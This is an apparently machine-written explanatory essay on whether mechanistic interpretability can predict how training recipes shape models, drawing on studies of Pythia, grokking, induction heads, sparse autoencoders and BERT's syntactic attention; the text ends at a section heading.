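# Can Interpretability Yield a Predictive Science of How Learned Systems Are Designed?

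## Two objects of study: the training recipe and the trained model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the learned mathematical functions behind chatbots, image generators and programs that predict protein shapes. Researchers in the field mostly study networks that have already been trained. They record a network's internal numbers while it runs, change some of them, and try to work out how the network produces its outputs. This is post hoc analysis, which starts after training and does not change the training itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal parts and algorithms that cause a network to behave as it does.

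Some researchers expect interpretability to lead to a general science of learned systems. Others reply that even an accurate description of a finished network won't let anyone predict what a new architecture, dataset or training objective will produce. The dispute involves both the *training recipe*, which is everything people choose before training begins, and the *trained model*, which is the network with the final weights that one run of a recipe produced. People can learn little about the model by reading the recipe without running it, and they can't tell which parts of the recipe mattered just by reading a full list of the model's weights.

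### How a recipe becomes a model

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides a concrete example of a training recipe. It released a family of small language models together with the data, code and settings used to train them, and interpretability researchers have used these models heavily since.

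Take the member with about a billion weights, Pythia-1B. Its architecture is a transformer, a stack of 16 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another, and a block of 8,192 neurons, which transform the information at a single position. The data is the Pile, a large curated collection of English text. The objective is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for the full list of weights and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities the network computes with them, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, small:

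$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\text{average of } \log p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

The loss falls as the network puts more probability on the tokens that actually come next.

The learning rule sets the weights. In its simplest form it is gradient descent:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $t$ counts the updates. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ holds one number per weight, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of each step. It is one of the *hyperparameters*, the numerical settings that people choose before training. The weights start out random, typically drawn from a bell curve. Developers compute each gradient on a batch of data rather than the whole dataset.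 Pythia's developers used batches of about two million tokens and Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They stopped after 143,000 updates and roughly 300 billion tokens, and the weights at that point are the trained model.

Nobody writes down the rules of English grammar at any stage of building a language model, yet the trained network follows many of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built. It also points out the oddity that a researcher can read every weight exactly, rerun every computation and alter any number, and still not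 understand the system. Simon and colleagues take some encouragement from this access, because when the governing equations and all the measurements are available, complexity is the only obstacle left for a science of these systems.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during a training run. Biderman and colleagues kept 154 of them for each Pythia model: one from before the first update, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one at every thousandth step after that. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The recipe specifies which bell curve the starting weights are drawn from, and the seed determines which values are drawn.

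Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds can answer the same question differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, changing only the seeds. Copies of the same size had similar overall accuracy, except for two runs in which the loss had spiked during training. But their agreement on individual test questions settled at only around 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A single recipe can therefore produce many different trained models, and a claim about the recipe has to hold across them.

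### Features and circuits

A language model given the words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced how Pythia-1B does this. The network has to detect that the subject is plural, move that information to the position where it predicts the verb, and raise the probability of "are" there.

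After training, the weights stay the same for every sentence, but the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes from a particular input, change. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, in this case the grammatical number of the subject. Sharkey and colleagues review much evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for features as *directions*, which are fixed weighted combinations of many activations. Such a combination can take high or low values, just as a single neuron can.

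A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The idea behind the term comes from *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. The circuit that Yao and colleagues assembled for subject-verb agreement has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject fire strongly on plural nouns, and head 7 in layer 13 carries the information forward. Eight neurons at the end of the phrase then affect the choice of verb, mostly favoring the correct form, though some work against it. The circuit covers only one route in the mechanism, and Yao and colleagues note that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

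### How researchers study a trained model

**Probing** tests whether a network's activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A researcher labels many inputs, records the activations on them, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the network may still not use it, because a probe detects correlations and can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output.

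**Ablation** tests for effects by removing something. The researcher sets a component's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and watches what happens to the behaviour. Yao and colleagues measured behaviour by the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. For the intact Pythia-1B this gap was 3.48, which makes the right verb about thirty times as probable as the wrong one. With the circuit's activations held at their averages the gap fell to 0.76, or about two to one. They call the lost share the circuit's necessity:

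$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

**Activation patching** replaces activations with those from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Run the network on the plural prompt and save its activations. Then run it on the singular prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones, and see whether the output moves from "is" toward "are". Because everything else about the prompts is the same, a shift points to components that deal with number and not, for instance, with the fact that the sentence is English. When Yao and colleagues swapped the circuit's activations between partner sentences, the gap went from 3.48 to −2.29. A complete reversal would have taken it to −3.48, so the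 circuit's sufficiency is

$$\frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} \approx 83\%$$

A signal can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that needs signals from both A and B. Corrupting either one destroys the behaviour, but when both are corrupt, repairing A alone does not restore it. If a signal from either A or B is enough, repairing one restores the behaviour, and corrupting only one has no effect because the other is still intact.

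**Circuit analysis** uses a series of such tests. The researcher picks a task and a set of inputs, treats the network as a graph of components and connections, and uses interventions to find the part of the graph that the task depends on. The researcher then proposes what each piece does and tests the proposals with further experiments. This takes a good deal of judgement. Yao and colleagues, for example, added some neurons by hand and pruned others, and they don't claim that their circuit is the smallest possible or that it performs best.

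**Sparse autoencoders** address the problem that neurons are poor units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual form. For an activation vector $h$, the encoder computes a list of coefficients $z$, the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, and training minimises

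$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

Each column of $D$ is one feature direction and $b$ is a constant offset. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, $\Omega(z)$ penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on the agreement task in Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the original suite, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations they rewrote. Fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of plain neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favors the features, because some of those units were bundles of whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Human raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons.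 Lamsiyah and colleagues caution, about the method as a whole, that a readable feature is not yet proof that the original network computes with it, even if the feature is useful for steering the model.

### Three questions, and what "design" means

Suppose Pythia-1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head partly explains why this particular model gave that output.

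One can also ask why training produced this behaviour and the mechanism behind it. The final weights do not record the training history, so Yao and colleagues examined checkpoints saved along the way. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried the information. By step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, although the model's behaviour had barely changed. They found similar shifts between heads in ten seeds of a smaller Pythia model, and say they cannot explain them.

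One can also ask what a different recipe would produce. Would agreement appear later with half as many heads, or develop in a different way if the corpus had few plural subjects? *Design* concerns this question, because it means choosing an architecture, data, an objective and a learning rule with good reason to expect a certain kind of model. People can sometimes answer the question for a single case without knowing anything about mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues retrained Pythia models with most pronouns in the last stretch of the data switched to feminine forms, and the models' gender bias on a targeted benchmark went down. They didn't need to find a circuit to learn this, and they couldn't have predicted it from the circuit for "are".

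A later paper by a partly overlapping team offers a way to measure progress on design. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name three abilities in order of difficulty:

- *Predicting training* means working out from the setup alone what some property of the model will be, if possible before the first update and at the latest while the run is still going.
- *Intervening on training* means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it while it is still under way.
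- *Designing training* means fixing the desired properties first and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

Developers can already predict some properties of a trained model from its training recipe. They routinely forecast its final loss from its size and computing budget, using curves fitted to earlier runs. They are much less able to forecast particular capabilities or biases.

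Biderman and colleagues regard the abilities to predict a property and to find a recipe for a desired one as necessary signs of understanding, but not sufficient. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it, or find a recipe by searching through enough configurations. Their goal remains a theory that explains why training has the effects it has, so good forecasts alone are not enough.

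The people who proposed this standard want the field to study training, so it isn't neutral. Sharkey and colleagues instead define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By their definition, a researcher could understand Pythia-1B very well without being able to predict anything about training. But they count improved network design among those practical goals, so the two standards overlap on design, and there it is fair to hold interpretability to the stricter standard of predicting training.

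The main positions differ over how to reach a predictive science. Many interpretability researchers expect features and circuits to recur from model to model, so that studies of trained models add up to a general science. Biderman and colleagues think a science of AI has to explain models through the training process that formed them. Simon and colleagues foresee a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, that predicts aggregate quantities. Others rely on controlled experiments, training many models that differ in one chosen ingredient to learn what that ingredient causes. Some see no need for a general theory, either because trial, benchmarking and repair already produce working systems or because they think networks are too complicated for theory to explain.

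## The case that analysing trained models leads to a general science

Interpretability researchers who hope for a general science often point out that other sciences began with close study of specimens. Olah and colleagues made this argument in 2020 with the example of the microscope, which languished as a scientific tool for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. That was a purely qualitative result, and cell theory came much later. When Theodor Schwann set out three claims about cells in 1839, the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues took this as encouragement to make three strong claims about neural networks before anyone could be sure of them:

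- Features are the fundamental units of networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It contains curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges at one orientation. Olah and colleagues generated images that made such a neuron fire strongly, and the images contained curves. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. They also inferred an algorithm from the weights, in which each detector adds up the outputs of simpler detectors placed along the curve. Then they set all the weights by hand to carry out that algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. A plausible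 but wrong explanation of the weights would probably have failed this test.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that interpretability research should meet the standards of natural science. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, and the prediction can turn out wrong. The drawback is that each claim covers only a tiny part of a network.

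A general science depends heavily on the third claim, which Olah and colleagues call universality. If every species had cells with completely different organelles, there would be little point in studying cells in general. They imagined a "periodic table of visual features", but their evidence was anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several kinds of vision network. If features do not recur across networks, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

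### Final weights and earlier checkpoints

Another argument is that once training stops, a network's response to an input depends on its weights and the input. Two networks with identical weights will behave identically, even if one was trained and someone set the other's weights by hand. So a good enough analysis of a deployed model's weights would let someone predict what it will do without knowing its training history.

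That proviso matters a lot, because history might turn out to be the easier route to the same knowledge. People who defend post hoc analysis on these grounds also tend to concede that developers can learn from it about the model they have built, but not how to build a different one. They want to use it as a check. A developer may have a training method that ought to produce a well-behaved model, be unable to prove that it does, and want to examine the model before releasing it.

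Proponents also argue that the analysis can be done during training. Probes and ablations are ways of learning about a set of weights, and they work just as well on a checkpoint from the middle of a run as on the finished model. Developers could use the results to guide the rest of the run, for example by finding a kind of case the model handles badly, training more on such cases, and checking again. On this view, the analysis is usually post hoc out of habit, not because the method requires it. Goodfire, which sells interpretability research and so has a stake in the matter, describes present training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and start again. It hopes to replace this with closed-loop control, which would use measurements taken during training to adjust the run. Even Biderman and colleagues, who want the field to move away from post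 hoc work, count studies of how circuits form among the most promising research. They object that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, and often at a single checkpoint.

Sharkey and colleagues want interpretability to eventually predict how a trained model will behave in situations that nobody has tested, including when a hidden trigger will set off bad behaviour. In the most ambitious version, researchers would identify every component of a network, find none that deals with bioweapons, and conclude that the model probably can't help anyone make one.

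Sharkey and colleagues also want to forecast which capabilities will arise during training or fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. They write that this requires methods that describe how mechanisms change as a network learns, as well as better descriptions of finished networks. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits the model already has. If that holds generally, inspecting a model beforehand could show which abilities fine-tuning is likely to bring out. Sharkey and colleagues think the field is still a long way from most of these goals.

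### Addition modulo 113

The most complete account of a mechanism and how it forms concerns a toy problem, addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 0 follows 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

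A person would do the sum by carrying digits, but the network uses rotation. Its first layer converts each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which together mark a point on a circle. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and $k$ is the number of times the circle goes round as $a$ runs through all 113 values. The main network in the study relied on five of these frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. The attention heads and neurons then add the two angles by means of the school identity

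$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and the matching one for the sine. Finally the output layer gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and for every $k$ this happens at the correct answer.

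For example, $50 + 80 = 130$, which is 17 modulo 113. At $c = 17$, $a+b-c$ equals 113, so each angle is $2\pi k$ and all five cosines equal 1. At $c = 18$, the $k = 14$ term is still about 0.71, but the other four are negative, and with equal weights the total drops from 5 to about −2. A single frequency would not separate the candidates well. With $k = 14$ alone, the wrong answer 25 would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies, 25 scores only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

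Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components slightly hurt performance.

Once they knew the algorithm, they could re-examine the training run with two new measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the algorithm.

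| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat on both | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly on test pairs | levels off | keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs the ordinary curves showed almost no sign of the circuit that was forming. The jump came only in the cleanup phase, when *weight decay*, a setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure toward simpler solutions), the networks did not grok.

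This explains the jump well, but only in hindsight. Both measures depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the network after training. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies. That measure doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance, but it rose sharply during cleanup, too late to give much warning. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

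Others have since taken the analysis of modular addition much further, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews some of that work. Different training hyperparameters can produce qualitatively different circuits, and simple networks without attention use every available frequency, whereas transformers use a few. Theorists also proved that a solution of this kind maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This partly explains why training would favour such a solution, but the proof came after researchers had already found the solution by analysing trained networks.

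The progress measures generalised less well. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that concentration on a few frequencies is a good indicator of grokking for addition. For multiplication, a better indicator is how unevenly the weights are split between sines and cosines.

Multiplication looked messier because the trained networks seemed to use all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the mess to the mathematical transform that researchers had applied. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$. Their product is therefore $3^5$, which is 5, and multiplying directly gives the same answer, since $2 \times 6 = 12$ leaves remainder 5. When the numbers are arranged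 by exponent, the network's representation again uses few frequencies, and the algorithm is the one for addition. This is about the best support the modular work gives for a general science, since researchers learned from one mechanism what to look for in another.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a mechanism in language models that uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position. The later one, the *induction head*, can then attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and it raises the probability of the token found there. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a text, the next "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. The mechanism works even on sequences of random tokens, so it can't be a memorised table of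 common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most *in-context learning*, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In transformers with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the later token gets about one and a half times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the repeated name "The Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

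Things that appear together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. One-layer transformers never form induction heads, because the mechanism needs one head to act before another. An attention head decides how strongly to attend to position $j$ by means of a vector called a key, $k_j$. In the modified "smeared key" design, head $h$ uses a blend of neighbouring keys:

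$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1, and the model learns $\alpha^h$ during training. Each key now carries information about the preceding token, so a single head can do the matching. If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with this change should acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. The one-layer models did acquire it, and the deeper models acquired it sooner.

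Olsson and colleagues used their understanding of a circuit to predict the effect of changing the recipe, which critics say post hoc analysis can't do. Their modest prediction covered whether an ability would appear and which way its timing would shift, but not how strong the ability would be. They also warn against inferring much from it about large models, for which their evidence was mostly correlational and came from about fifteen points in training.

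Later work complicated the account of both the persistence of in-context learning and the role of induction heads. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. The network could find the label by matching the character to earlier examples in the same sequence, or it could store each character's fixed label in its weights. To see which it was doing, they tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only matching helps. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with identical settings had seen no decline at the setting most favourable to in-context learning, but it had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.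 With a moderate penalty on large weights, in-context learning persisted for as long as they trained. They did not test large language models, and they suggest that the statistics of natural language may delay the decline there.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. Function-vector heads produce a compact signal for the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this signal to a network's activations can make the network do the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt gave the models ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question, and ablated heads of each kind. Because some heads score high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt also ran the comparison with the overlap removed.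 Ablating function-vector heads still seriously impaired performance. In models above a billion weights, ablating induction heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads.

The conflict with the 2022 result arises largely because the two teams measured different things. On the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrows with size. Model size also matters for learning from examples, where the two kinds were about equally important in the smallest model. Olsson and colleagues found a real effect, but induction heads are not the main source of the ability most people mean by "in-context learning". Anyone forecasting in-context learning from a training recipe must first choose which of the two quantities to forecast.

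Yin and Steinhardt also examined the Pythia checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, close to the window that Olsson and colleagues reported for other models. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many of them began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training, which they leave for future work.

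### Following features through a training run

A circuit study follows a few components that a researcher already knows about. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tried to follow tens of thousands of features at once, in two Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained separately on each checkpoint would produce a separate dictionary each time, with no guarantee that the entries match. They used a *crosscoder*, which learns one list of features for all the checkpoints together. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$ for input $x$, the crosscoder computes

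$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that leaves only a few features active. All checkpoints share the feature values $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$ for rebuilding its activations. Training penalises using many features or long decoder vectors, so a feature's vector shrinks to almost nothing at any checkpoint where the feature plays no part. The vector's length across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appears and how strong it becomes.

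Ge and colleagues tracked features across 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Some features, mostly responses to particular tokens, existed before training. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000, when feature directions also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. Most features lasted once formed. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, in a sample of 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the mechanism, because an induction head relies on the output of a previous-token head.

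The dates are harder to reconcile with the other study of Pythia, in which induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. Yin and Steinhardt scored attention patterns on repeated random tokens, whereas Ge and colleagues tracked features in a middle layer on ordinary text, so their dates need not agree. But the difference means that the point in training at which induction forms is not yet well defined.

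The crosscoder also needs all the checkpoints it compares, including the last one, before it can produce its list of features. Researchers likewise could not compute the progress measures for modular addition until the run was over. Internal analysis has found quantities that a theory of training should predict, such as the growth of a circuit while the loss stays flat or the step at which a kind of feature forms. So far researchers have found them mostly in small models and after training. The smeared-key experiment is the exception, because Olsson and colleagues used their knowledge of a circuit to predict what an altered architecture would learn.

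## The case that a model cannot be explained without its training history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks interpretability researchers often mistake a pleasing story for an explanation. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once thought small birds fed cuckoo chicks out of Christian hospitality. After Darwin, biologists looking at the same behaviour could see that the cuckoo was exploiting its host, because they now had an idea of how the behaviour had arisen.

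Saphra's comparison with evolution suggests several possible histories for a structure that someone finds in a trained network:

- It may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone. It did useful work early in training and no longer does.
- It may be a *side effect* that never did any work, like the large part of our DNA that has no influence on our bodies.
- It may be a *prerequisite* for something that formed later, as simple light sensing had to come before the complex eye.
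- It may be a *competitor* that held back another structure, as a keen sense of smell can leave an animal with poorer sight.

A researcher who has only the final weights can't tell these histories apart. Ablation can show that the network no longer needs a structure, but not whether the structure ever mattered, or whether the network could have learned its present abilities without it. Ablation can also make a component look central when it isn't, because removing it produces activations that never occurred in training, and these may disrupt the network. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 interview, Saphra gives the example of a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French. The neuron may only interact strongly with the rest of the network.

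Saphra concedes that watching a training run does not establish causes. That takes intervention, which is why biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Saphra also concedes that some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see long before anyone had a theory of evolution, and a researcher can likewise show from a finished model that a neuron fires on a certain property. Saphra's essay ends with a modest request that researchers repeat any analysis of a trained model on several earlier checkpoints.

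These concessions are compatible with the argument that a network's weights and input fully determine its output. The final weights determine what a structure does now, but not whether the network needed it in order to learn, which is a fact about training.

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues argue more broadly in a 2026 position paper that an explanation of one output covers one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process applies to every model that the process produces. They complain that developers tend to patch the finished product instead. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not remove the model's bias.

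### Neurons that respond to one class

Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. They look meaningful, and researchers measure how specialised they are with a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

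Earlier ablation studies had disagreed about whether these neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation tests only how a network copes without a neuron that was there throughout its training. To learn whether networks need to develop selectivity at all, they added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

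A negative $\alpha$ penalises average selectivity during training, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting. In ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, trained on the reduced image collection Tiny ImageNet, a penalty of $\alpha = -1$ cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Penalties beyond about −3.5 harmed accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried. They also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved into combinations of neurons, and found that it had declined there too.

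This does not explain why training produces selectivity that the network can do without. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity while training a larger network, ResNet-50, on the full ImageNet collection. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. They also applied a very strong penalty on selectivity, $\alpha = -20$, to the early and middle layers. Networks penalized from the start of training did significantly worse than normal ones, but accuracy hardly suffered if the penalty began after as little as one epoch.

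So the selective neurons in those layers seem to be vestigial. Ranadive and colleagues suspect the neurons serve as crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost linearly, but they don't know how the shortcuts help later learning. Networks that had the penalty for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, so the early phase isn't strictly necessary.

Advocates of studying training sometimes oversimplify this evidence. Biderman and colleagues write that selective neurons damage performance and that their early origin explains why, but reducing selectivity improved accuracy in only one of the three networks that Leavitt and Morcos tested. The other two could lose much of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy, but they did not improve. In ResNet-50, a penalty of −1 made little difference. Ablation had already shown that trained networks could do without many selective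 neurons. Studying training added an explanation of where these neurons came from and showed that they matter for about one epoch.

### Changing when syntactic attention appears

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether an attention pattern in BERT is a prerequisite for its grammatical ability. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and during training some of its attention heads come to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. This *syntactic attention structure* appeared abruptly in all three seeds, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards the models improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair.

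The order fits the idea that the structure makes the ability possible, but both could have a common cause. There was also a reason for doubt: across seeds, models with more of the structure were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss to

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps the averages over three seeds were:

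| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | General language tasks | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training removed the sudden improvement in grammar, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on the structure. But Chen and colleagues call the structure "necessary", which is too strong given the final scores. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP, and the suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over that. Chen and colleagues accept that the models eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discourages a model from attending to words it needs for many grammatical judgements,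 so part of the loss in ability may come from missing information.

More surprisingly, a short period of suppression made the structure appear earlier and more strongly once the penalty was lifted. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and eventually prevented it from forming. Models with the structure suppressed also showed an earlier drop in loss, at around step 6,000, apparently because they were learning a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty in the middle of that drop produced the worst models. Nobody could have inferred these effects from the final weights of a normally trained BERT.

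The benefit of brief suppression is small. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, and the advantage faded in longer runs.

### Runs that end in different basins

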